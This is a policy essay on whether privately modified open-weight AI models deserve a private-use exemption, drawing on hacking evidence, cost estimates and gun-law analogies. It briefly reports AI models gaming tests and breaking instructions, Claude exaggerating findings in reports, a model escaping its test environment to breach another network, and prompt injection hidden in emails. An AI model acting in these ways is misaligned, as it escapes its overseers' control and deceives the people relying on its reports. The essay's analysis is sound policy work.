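The clearest evidence of harm from modified open-weight models concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This requires no scaffolding, because a single request produces an image.

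Evidence about cyberattacks is more recent and less clear. In August 2026, researchers at Dream reported that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Booz Allen attributes what seems to be the same operation to suspected Chinese state actors. "Open-source agents" could mean that only the scaffolding was open-source, not the model. Even if the attackers used an open-weight model, a government's hackers have far more help than a person at home.

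The small number of public cases is a poor guide to how often this happens. Anthropic found its two cases by monitoring its own service, but nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model. Investigators may have only evidence from the victim's side, which may not show what model the attacker used. Police have a similar problem when they recover a homemade gun but don't learn who made it.

Controlled tests give a better idea of what is possible. The Firefox test exploited a delay in software updates. Developers often publish a security fix before users receive it, so an attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and target people who still have the old version. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, but Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases.

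The model built web pages that could read files from a Firefox user's computer and send them to an attacker, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). Firefox has more than 200 million users, though an attack like this would reach only those who opened the page before updating. The researchers, from Epoch AI, couldn't get the same result with Google's Chrome browser. They worked offline and harmed nobody.

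Of the evidence, this experiment comes closest to the situation of a person at home, because it used a downloadable model and a budget many people could afford. It shows that the model could do the technical work. But it doesn't show that a beginner could have set it up, because specialists designed the experiment and knew what to ask for.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models, which people can use only through a developer's service.

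Open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity in October 2026, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, compared with 157 for a closed model from March, 162 for one from April and 171 for the best closed models in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

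The gap is smaller on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

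The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

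A model that is six months behind can still be dangerous, because an attacker only needs to beat the target's defences. GLM-5.3 scored just five points below Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted security teams in April because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own. The delay gave those teams time to fix flaws before anyone could download a model of similar ability.

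### What does it cost to run one?

The weights are free to download, but a leading model is far too large for an ordinary home computer. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, then one of the best open-weight models, would cost $256,000, not including servers.

Today's models can be larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to the news digest Glonce (2026), and Tunguz, who writes an investment blog, gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. Solaiman and colleagues' figures for memory and chip prices allow a rough estimate:

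- Storing the weights, at one byte each: 2.8 terabytes
- Adding about 20% for the memory used while running: 3.36 terabytes
- Chips needed, at 141 gigabytes each: 24
- Cost, at $32,000 a chip: $768,000

Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the number of chips and cut the cost to $384,000, though the model might perform worse. The chip prices date from early 2025, so the total could be quite different now.

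Renting is more realistic for most people. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for fine-tuning, 24 chips would cost about $1,150 a day. Running the full model for a weekend would cost roughly $2,300, if a provider had the chips available at that price.

In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack, in which a model could read and write up to 100 million tokens, cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two closed Claude models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices for their own shared services. Someone running a privately modified model would have to pay for whole machines, which is cheap per task only if they keep the machines busy.

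The alternative is a smaller model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models' performance within a year. If that is still true, a good home computer can now run a model about as capable, on general tests, as the leading models at the time of the espionage campaign. The developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that anyone with some savings can already run GLM 5.3-flash day and night, and that it needs almost no supervision. The claim about supervision is harder to accept, because even larger models still often make mistakes.

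### How many attempts a day?

Suppose someone runs 20 copies of a model and each finishes a task every ten minutes. Each copy completes 144 tasks a day, so together they complete 2,880. This assumes every task is short and needs no human attention. The espionage case and AISI's tests provide more realistic inputs.

If finding a way into a network takes one to four hours, as in Anthropic's example, 20 copies of the model can make 120 to 480 attempts a day. But a person also has to spend two to ten minutes reviewing each attempt. In eight hours, one person can review only 48 to 240 attempts, which is enough to keep eight to ten copies busy and would leave the rest idle.

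AISI's prices for GLM-5.2 range from $6.12 for a short task that the model solved every time to $46 for the long simulated attack. The espionage group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a "handful". If that means five, its success rate was one in six.

| | Illustration | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Attempts by 20 copies in a day | 2,880 | 120 | 480 |
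| Human review per attempt | None | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Attempts one person can handle | 2,880 | 48 | 240 |
| Daily cost of those attempts | $17,600 to $132,500 | $290 to $2,200 | $1,500 to $11,000 |
| Break-ins if one in six works | 480 | 8 | 40 |

Even eight break-ins a day is far more than either attacker achieved, since the extortionist affected about one organisation every two days. The one-in-six rate is probably much too high for a lone person, because it comes from a professional team that chose its targets. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after step 11 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

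If only one attempt in 100 works, the slow case produces about one break-in every two days, close to the extortionist's rate. So a person could cause serious harm with a tool that nearly always fails, although this comparison doesn't prove that the true success rate is one in 100.

Repeated attempts on one target may add little, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places. If 48 attempts each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 38% chance that at least one worked, but 48 attempts by copies of one model on a well-defended bank may be little better than three or four. Making many attempts is more useful when they are spread across many targets with different weaknesses.

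The amount a person can review also stops being a limit when software can check the results. In the Firefox test, software could check whether a page had read the file, so the model could keep trying without asking anyone. The main limit was then money, with each working attack costing about $1,000.

### What still gets in the way

Someone who rents chips needs an account with a cloud provider, which can then check who they are. Buying the chips avoids this but costs far more. Either way, setting up a large model across many chips takes technical knowledge, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. Ready-made interfaces are reducing the skill required, though.

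A criminal also has to choose targets, understand what the model has found and turn stolen data into money without being caught. A model can help with each task, but a beginner may not notice when its advice is wrong. Claude's reports during the espionage campaign often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

Open-weight models have similar problems. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete some multi-stage attacks but cheated and broke its instructions in other tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work (Mantell and Stewart).

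A model that ignores instructions is a worse tool for a criminal, but it could also cause harm that its owner didn't intend. Booz Allen describes a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight at home can't be sure it will stay within its task either.

Tests can make attacks look easier than they are. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

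Defenders can use AI too, and they often get the best models first. Before GLM-5.3 was available, security teams with access to Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. OpenAI scanned Linux with an unreleased model and reported the flaws it found, with suggested fixes. Glonce puts the cost at $1.2 million for 948 working attacks, or about $1,280 each. Each Firefox attack cost a similar amount, but OpenAI could afford to look for hundreds of flaws at once.

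These fixes protect people only after they install them. Until then, attackers can study each fix, so finding flaws faster can increase the risk to people who update slowly. In October 2026 there was a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures, and the people who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to patch the internet. This is less reassuring for a small clinic whose router nobody has updated in years than for a company with its own security team.

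## Do the reasons for exempting private use hold for AI models?

The reasons for exempting private use hold for most modified AI models, because most modifications are harmless. Those reasons are much weaker for the few modifications that make a model good at hurting strangers. A government can't assume that the owner of such a model will do little damage or bear most of the risk, so the only reasons left for an exemption are privacy, liberty and the difficulty of policing homes.

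### The argument against an exemption

The argument has three steps:

1. A private-use exemption makes sense where keeping a thing private keeps its harm small.
2. A person with a modified model and scaffolding can harm many strangers without giving anyone a copy.
3. So the fact that someone has kept a model private doesn't show that its harm is small.

Copyright shows most clearly why private use can suggest limited harm, because a film copied and kept at home costs the studio one sale at most. But an AI model can send fraudulent emails without being shared, and if it does, keeping it private is almost no evidence that the harm is limited.

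A government needs more reason to leave owners of private models alone than the fact that they haven't shared them. It may have good reasons to do so, and most private models may still be harmless.

Gun owners have a strong reply. A homemade pistol can also kill a stranger without leaving its maker's hands, yet federal law lets people make one and punishes the shooting. If the second step defeats the exemption for models, it seems to defeat the exemption for pistols too. Anyone who would exempt only one has to point to a difference between them.

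American gun law is much stricter about grenades and machine guns, which let one person hurt many at once, than about ordinary pistols. Silencers don't fit this pattern, since Congress restricted them too. Still, the law shows that a legislature can exempt pistols without exempting everything a person might build at home. Modified AI models may also differ in how many people one person could hurt with them, so an exemption for private use could cover some models and not others.

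### How a model differs from a pistol

The main difference is how many people one owner can affect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares a person who uses a car as a weapon today with one who might use a fleet of cars in the future. A gunman has to aim each shot, while a person with hacking agents could try to break into dozens of computer systems a day, even if most attempts fail. But victims of a break-in usually lose money or privacy, and a thousand stolen passwords may be less bad than one death.

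Models can also cause harm faster than people can respond. A gunman is usually near the victims, so they can run and somebody can call the police. Copies of a model can work through a list of targets overnight, and the victims may not find out for weeks.

Misuse of a private model is also harder to trace than misuse of a homemade gun, though it is unclear how much harder. Someone who fires an unmarked pistol may be seen or filmed at the scene, while someone who attacks with a private model can be far from the victim and has no account for an AI company to check. The attacker may still leave traces on the victim's network or get caught collecting the money. The DeepMind paper predicts that AI will help criminals evade surveillance but says it could also help investigators.

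A modified model can also cause harm that its owner didn't intend. Unlike a pistol in a locked drawer, a model running as an agent can do harm while its owner sleeps. The modification itself can also go wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Someone who trains a model to answer customers' emails could therefore make it more willing to follow a harmful instruction hidden in one of them. The threat of prison does little to prevent an accident that the owner doesn't know is possible.

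Models may also change who can cause serious harm. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that mass killing takes both ability and motive, and few people have both. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. A virologist might be able to, but usually has a career and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that AI could give the loner the virologist's skills.

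Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in people worrying about open ones. He raises a good objection to his own argument, that people who could use AI to carry out a biological attack may not want to. An attack might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular people, and it may require months of careful work, which most disturbed people may not have the patience for. He replies that these motives could change and that a rare motive has to appear only once. Still, he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible.

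### A formula for the harm

A simple formula separates the parts of the disagreement:

**Expected harm = holders × share who cause harm × harm per such holder**

Holders are the people who have a particular kind of model. The second factor is the share of holders who cause harm in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The third is the average harm each of those people causes.

Rules on distribution affect the first factor by limiting how many people get a copy. Criminal penalties mainly affect the second. A private-use exemption is based on the assumption that the third is small.

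The numbers below are invented. The first two factors stay fixed and only the third rises. Harm is measured by the number of victims, assuming each suffers the same injury.

| Holders | Share who cause harm in a year | Victims per such holder | Expected victims in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
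| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Each row has the same ten harmful owners and 99,990 harmless ones. In the last row, a distribution rule would have to cut the number of owners from 100,000 to 100 to bring expected victims back down to ten, even if it removed harmful and harmless owners in equal proportion. If it deterred 90,000 law-abiding hobbyists and none of the ten harmful owners, there would still be 10,000 victims.

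*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a related objection to restricting distribution. Researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through its developer's own service, so withholding the weights doesn't always prevent their removal. But a developer can inspect the training examples sent to its service or close the user's account, and it can't do either once somebody has the weights at home.

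The formula gives an average, which can mislead when harm is rare. If there are 1,000 holders, 1 in 10,000 causes harm each year, and each of them harms 1,000 people, the average is 100 victims a year, but about nine years out of ten would have none. A few years without harm would therefore be weak evidence that the models were safe.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) models the extreme case, assuming that E people each have the means to end civilisation and that each has the same chance, P, of using it in any year. P includes accidents and faulty design as well as malice. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − P)^(E × *y*), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

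To estimate E, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years. If they all had such a weapon and each had a one-in-100-million chance of using it in a year, the median survival time would be nearly 390 years. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would be less than four years. Sotos was writing about engineered diseases, and the AI attacks documented so far have been far less destructive. The model is still useful because it shows that the harmlessness of most people is little reassurance if one exception can do enough damage.

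These factors can all change. If more hobbyists download a model, the number of holders rises but the share who cause harm may fall. If AI gives skills to people who already want to hurt others, that share may rise. Better defences reduce the harm each attacker can do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that technology which can be used for good or ill should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This would be a sensible test for a private-use exemption if a government could apply it, but that is difficult because the same model can help people find flaws to fix or to exploit. Which side a model favours may also vary by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

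The formula also leaves out benefits. A model that helps 99,990 out of 100,000 people may be worth some risk from the other ten, just as society accepts some deaths from cars.

### The five reasons, one by one

Whether the original reasons for exempting private makers apply depends on what the modification does. Training a model to write in a minority language makes it more useful without making it noticeably more dangerous, while training a capable model to break into networks makes it a better weapon.

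Many cases fall between these. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some of those people may only want a model that will write violent fiction, and removing a weak model's refusals adds little danger. *Beyond the Binary* notes that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ greatly in capability and risk. So the danger depends on the original model as well as the change.

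| Reason for the exemption | Harmless modification | Dangerous modification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One person's output is small | Weakens, but it hardly matters | Fails |
| 2. The risk falls mainly on the maker | Mostly survives | Fails |
| 3. Policing homes is costly and intrusive | Survives | Survives, but can be outweighed |
| 4. The government's power may be limited | Depends on the government | Depends on the government |
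| 5. Making may be a protected liberty | Survives | Weakens |

A model's owner can keep it producing output day and night. This doesn't matter if the model is translating recipes, but if it is attacking strangers, the first reason fails. The government then doesn't need the aggregation argument to justify acting, because one owner could do serious damage alone, unlike the wheat farmer in *Wickard v. Filburn*.

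**Who bears the risk.** People who rely on their own badly trained model for tax advice mostly hurt themselves. A hacking model puts other people at risk without their consent, so Mill's harm principle doesn't protect its owner. That alone doesn't justify a ban, because the model may also have innocent uses, as Mill said of poisons.

Of the reasons for exempting private use, the difficulty of policing homes applies best to AI models. Someone can do a short fine-tune at home without anyone outside noticing. To find out who had done one, officials would have to search computers that also hold people's letters, photographs and medical records. For harmless modifications, that would be a large intrusion for almost no benefit.

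Policing private use is difficult and intrusive, but a large enough danger can outweigh that reason for exempting it. The ban on home distilling shows that a legislature can even adopt a stricter rule because an activity is hidden. A possession offence, like Britain's new one for tools that make child abuse images, can also be useful without routine searches, because police can charge someone whose computer they already have grounds to examine.

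**Government power.** Congress could probably regulate private modification of AI models under *Gonzales v. Raich* if courts treated it as economic activity, but that is less certain for weights downloaded for free than for cannabis. A Fifth Circuit challenge to the machine-gun ban could narrow Congress's power over things people keep at home. Neither limit would stop a state such as California from acting.

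**Liberty.** Most people who modify a model do it as a hobby, for work or out of curiosity, and a free society should need a good reason to interfere. The case for allowing dangerous modifications is weaker, because a right to make things for oneself doesn't normally include a right to put strangers at serious risk. Some gun-rights writers disagree and think the danger is part of the reason to protect AI.

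### The gun-rights case for private AI

Most people who defend open-weight models say the danger is small or manageable. In *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, the gun-rights group Open Source Defense agrees that AI is dangerous but argues that "dangerous technology should be decentralized", because its good effects will solve the bad ones. The group considers the Second Amendment a better model for defending AI than the First, and wants Americans to think of AI in terms of rights to "create, sell, buy, and possess" it.

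The group had already applied this argument to technology in general. It called guns "the original e/acc" in a passage reprinted in Shooting News Weekly's *How to Preserve Gun Rights* (2024). E/acc is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible.

Defense Distributed, which publishes gun files, has issued a "Digital Second Amendment" that claims a right to "keep and deploy models", according to an article on Binance. The investor Boyle (2025) points out in *The Right to Bear Technology* that the Second Amendment names a particular technology, arms, and sees the amendment as the source of a wider American belief in a right to use technology.

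These arguments go beyond a private-use exemption because they claim a right to sell AI as well as possess it, so they don't support a line between private use and distribution. They are also more political than legal. Boyle accepts that the Constitution doesn't directly codify a general right to technology, and courts still disagree about whether the Second Amendment protects even making a gun at home.

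The comparison to guns could also hurt a person who wants to keep a powerful hacking model. That person might be better off calling the model software, because if a court accepted that it was a weapon, the government could argue that it was more like a machine gun than a pistol.

In Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, the gun-rights columnist Sensiba argues that a ban on advanced AI will fail once people can develop it in a basement, just as 3D printing has weakened gun control. But Sensiba would still stop AI from controlling power plants and, in most situations, weapons, and would limit the resources an AI program can use. These rules on use could apply to a private model. One reader objected to comparing the regulation of software with the infringement of a "God-given right".

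In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute likens the case for open access to the most advanced AI to the saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. He imagines giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. He is mainly responding to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that a balance of power makes AI safe. Wroe doubts that billions of people with powerful AI would reach a stable balance, or that they would do so without a period of severe cyberattacks. He also notes that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats.

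That exception weakens the general argument, because making it means accepting that defenders may not keep up everywhere. The argument is more plausible in cybersecurity, but the comparison with armed self-defence is still poor. A gun owner might stop an attacker in person, whereas people usually avoid harm from a cyberattack by installing a software company's fix, which doesn't require them to own a hacking model. Private models help more indirectly, when independent researchers use them to find and report flaws.

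### Privacy, research and concentrated power

Defenders of private modification have better arguments than the analogy to guns, including privacy. A person who runs a model at home can ask about an illness or a divorce without sending the question to a company. A rule that required owners to register their modifications, or let officials inspect them, would reduce that privacy even for people whose models were harmless.

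Another reason to exempt private use is that it allows research and repair. Researchers may have to alter a model in a dangerous way to learn how easily someone could misuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Owners may also want to correct a model's mistakes after its developer has lost interest in it. Konwinski (2026) makes the wider case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*: "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He compares AI with medicine and aviation, which improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

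This is a good argument for letting many people study models. It is weaker for someone who alters a model and tells nobody, since others can't learn from work they never see. It also concerns mistakes, whereas Wroe worries about deliberate misuse. An exemption for research would still matter, because people often work privately for months before they publish.

The most serious of these arguments is that restrictions could concentrate power. If only governments and a few companies may alter advanced models, they decide what those models will and won't do for everyone else. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, writes in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence". He accepts that the risks are real, but says there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists during the National Security Agency's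 mass surveillance, and the loss of freedom turned out not to be worth it.

Wroe calls this a false choice, because elected and accountable governments can regulate AI without keeping it for themselves, but that depends on the government. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued the US Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices over what it describes as secret rules for approving the release of AI models. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* says that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that restricted how their technology could be used. These are a litigant's claims, but it is reasonable to worry about giving officials control over private models under secret rules.

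These concerns justify a broad exemption for ordinary modifications, but they don't justify extending it to a private model trained to attack hospitals. A government could forbid such models and still leave people free to run, study and change nearly all others.

### Are existing crimes enough?

Computer hacking, fraud and murder are already crimes, whatever tools the offender uses. If those laws work, a government can leave private models unregulated and punish the people who misuse them.

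Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the best version of this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to rules that restrict people who have done no harm because somebody else might do harm. Their examples are mostly restrictions on AI companies, but the objection is stronger for a person at home, who hasn't supplied the tool to a wrongdoer.

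They also think such rules tend to grow. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no similar bottleneck. If open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, a government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of private hands would have to restrict more and more research and software.

Kapoor and Narayanan give two earlier examples of restraint. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

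Automated tools for finding software flaws are a closer precedent. They have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became important mainly as a defence. The paper acknowledges that the change was painful. Early internet attacks upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and teenagers took down major websites. The paper says schools, hospitals and small government agencies are likely to be at real risk from AI too, and acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt new technology, which is a slow process.

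The argument is strongest where society can withstand the first few attacks and learn from them, as with fraud and most break-ins. Victims can often recover, companies can fix the flaw, and police may catch some of the people responsible.

The case for exempting private use is weaker where the first successful misuse of a model could kill many people. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack still takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control those instead of the models. But Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 flu. Such controls would need to be much stronger before governments could rely on them.

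Existing criminal law also covers accidents poorly. The main American law against spreading malicious software requires intentional damage, so it wouldn't apply to a hobbyist whose agent broke into a stranger's network without being told to. The victim could perhaps sue for negligence, but few hobbyists could pay for the damage an agent might do to a large company or a hospital.

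## Where else could the line be drawn, and could it be enforced?

A government has at least six alternatives to the line between private use and distribution. It can punish only harmful acts, impose duties when a model acts on outsiders, cap computing power, ban specific capabilities, control which weights developers release, or regulate the companies that supply models and computers. A legislature can combine most of these, but none of them lets officials see what a person does with a model on a home computer.

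### Punishing only harmful acts

Under this rule, people can modify a model however they like and become liable only if they use it to break into a computer, defraud someone or commit another crime. American law already treats most private modification roughly this way, as it does ordinary homemade pistols. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to restricting people who have done no harm supports keeping this rule.

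The main weakness is that a law against break-ins doesn't apply until somebody attempts one, and an automated attacker may get into several banks before anyone responds. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also sells online access to its models, so this may not have been a private copy, but the timing problem would be the same.

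Accidents are easier to deal with. A legislature could make owners pay for any damage their agents do, even if the owners weren't careless, as courts often do with people who keep dangerous animals. But many owners couldn't pay. The threat of a lawsuit also deters less as the damage grows, because an owner with $20,000 has no more to lose from causing $10 million of damage than from causing $20,000.

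### Duties when a model acts on outsiders

The rules for home-built aircraft suggest another approach, which is to leave building alone and regulate flight. Under a similar rule for AI, people could alter a model, test it and run it on their own files without telling anyone. Duties would begin once the model ran unattended on the open internet and took actions that affected other people or their computers. "Unattended" could mean without a person approving each action.

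Reading a public web page probably shouldn't count, since almost every agent does that. Sending messages, opening accounts and probing a computer for flaws should. The owner might then have to:

- keep a log of what the model does
- give the agent an identifier that lets its targets complain to someone
- limit how long it can run and how much it can spend
- stop it when a regulator reports that it is causing harm, as the FCC can require for radio devices

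Existing law contains parts of such a rule. Since 2019 California has forbidden people to conceal that a bot is artificial in order to deceive someone into a purchase or influence a vote. Sensiba, the gun-rights columnist who defends private use of AI at home, would still restrict what AI may control.

Criminals would ignore these duties, but doing so would make them easier to convict. A prosecutor who had traced an attack to someone's computer would only have to show that the agent ran without a log or an identifier, not that its owner intended the damage. The duties would also help prevent accidents, because a careful hobbyist who set a time limit would be less likely to leave an agent running long enough to do serious damage.

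This trigger misses harm that doesn't travel over the internet. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open-weight Chinese model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked. But such a conversation affects no outsider until someone releases a virus, and by then it is much too late for a duty to begin.

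It also matters whether the law refers to contacting outsiders or affecting them. A lender's model can score loan applicants without sending them anything. A rule based on effects would cover the lender, but owners would find it harder to know when their duties started.

### Caps on computing power or copies

Federal law caps how many gallons a person can brew at home, and a similar cap could limit how much AI a person can run without a licence. The AI laws in California and the EU count the computing power people use to train a model, so a cap on running one would be new. Sensiba's suggestion to limit the resources an AI program can use is similar.

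A limit on stored copies doesn't work well, because someone with only one copy could still use it to direct 20 agents. Even a limit of one session would allow a lot of harm. If each attempt to find a way into a network takes one to four hours, a single session can make 6 to 24 attempts a day. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, that session would break into a network every 4 to 17 days on average.

A cap on chip-hours is easier to define. Suppose anyone using more than 100 chip-hours a day needed a licence. A home computer with one graphics chip can use at most 24, so its owner would never need one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, needs roughly 24 data-centre chips, so someone could run it for about four hours a day without a licence.

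Such a cap would restrain people who needed the largest models, but they could divide the work among six accounts or six friends. It would also weaken over time, since models that fit on a home computer have tended to catch up with leading models within about a year. And it would miss some serious harms, such as AI abuse images, which people make with models well below 10 billion weights, as NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* pointed out in 2024.

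The cost of computing already limits, to some extent, what people can do with open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that a senior engineer at Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, argued that publishing weights changes little because most people can't run the most advanced models at a threatening scale. The engineer works for a company that publishes weights, and was talking about threats to China's national security. A model run at a much smaller scale could threaten a local hospital.

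### Bans on named capabilities

Some things are so dangerous that legislatures ban them even in private, as US federal law does with machine guns and Britain does with abuse-image generators. A similar law for AI might require permission to train a model to design pathogens or to break into networks on its own.

Chinese scholars and officials have started drawing up such lists, but these cover publishing or exporting a model, not keeping one. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the scholar Huang Li to bar developers from publishing weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and to restrict exports of AI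 technology that helps people find software flaws.

A ban on possession would be hard to word, because GLM-5.3 can build attacks without modification. If the law covered every model that could do this, it would criminalize people who had downloaded GLM-5.3 to write ordinary software. If it covered only models made or adapted for attacks, as the British offence does for abuse images, a criminal could avoid it by using GLM-5.3 unchanged.

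Someone also has to measure what a model can do, and the result depends on the scaffolding, which is the software and tools around the model. A model may fail a hacking test when run in a simple loop but pass it with better tools, so an owner could break the law without knowing it. A fair offence would therefore require that the owner knew about the capability or trained the model to have it.

These problems are smaller for capabilities that few people have a good reason to want. Thousands of security workers need models that can find software flaws, while far fewer people need one that can improve a virus. A short list of restricted capabilities could require the second group to get permission without affecting the first.

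### Control over which weights come out

A model is easiest to control before anyone outside the company has it. A government could forbid developers from publishing certain weights, or require a staged release, in which a developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. Rules on pistol kits are a partial precedent, since they also regulate the supplier before the customer does any work.

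In 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, compared three policies: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA thought restrictions might make it harder to build biological weapons. But it also thought they would hamper safety research and could drive investment abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights. That July it recommended that the government monitor open weights but not restrict them, because it didn't think the evidence justified restrictions, though it left open the possibility of restricting them later. The evidence has changed a lot since then, as no open-weight model in 2024 could build working attacks on a current web browser.

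The US federal government still has no general rule against publishing model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

In 2026 the administration set up an officially voluntary review of new frontier models. It reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). By mid-October the White House still hadn't published the framework, and it was unclear which models it would cover (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

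The administration was also weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, and an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, that those three and other companies had replied with an open letter. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over allegations of copying American models' abilities, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, but the weights of its GLM-5.3 model are still publicly available. Congress has passed restrictions only on what the government buys and uses,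 such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

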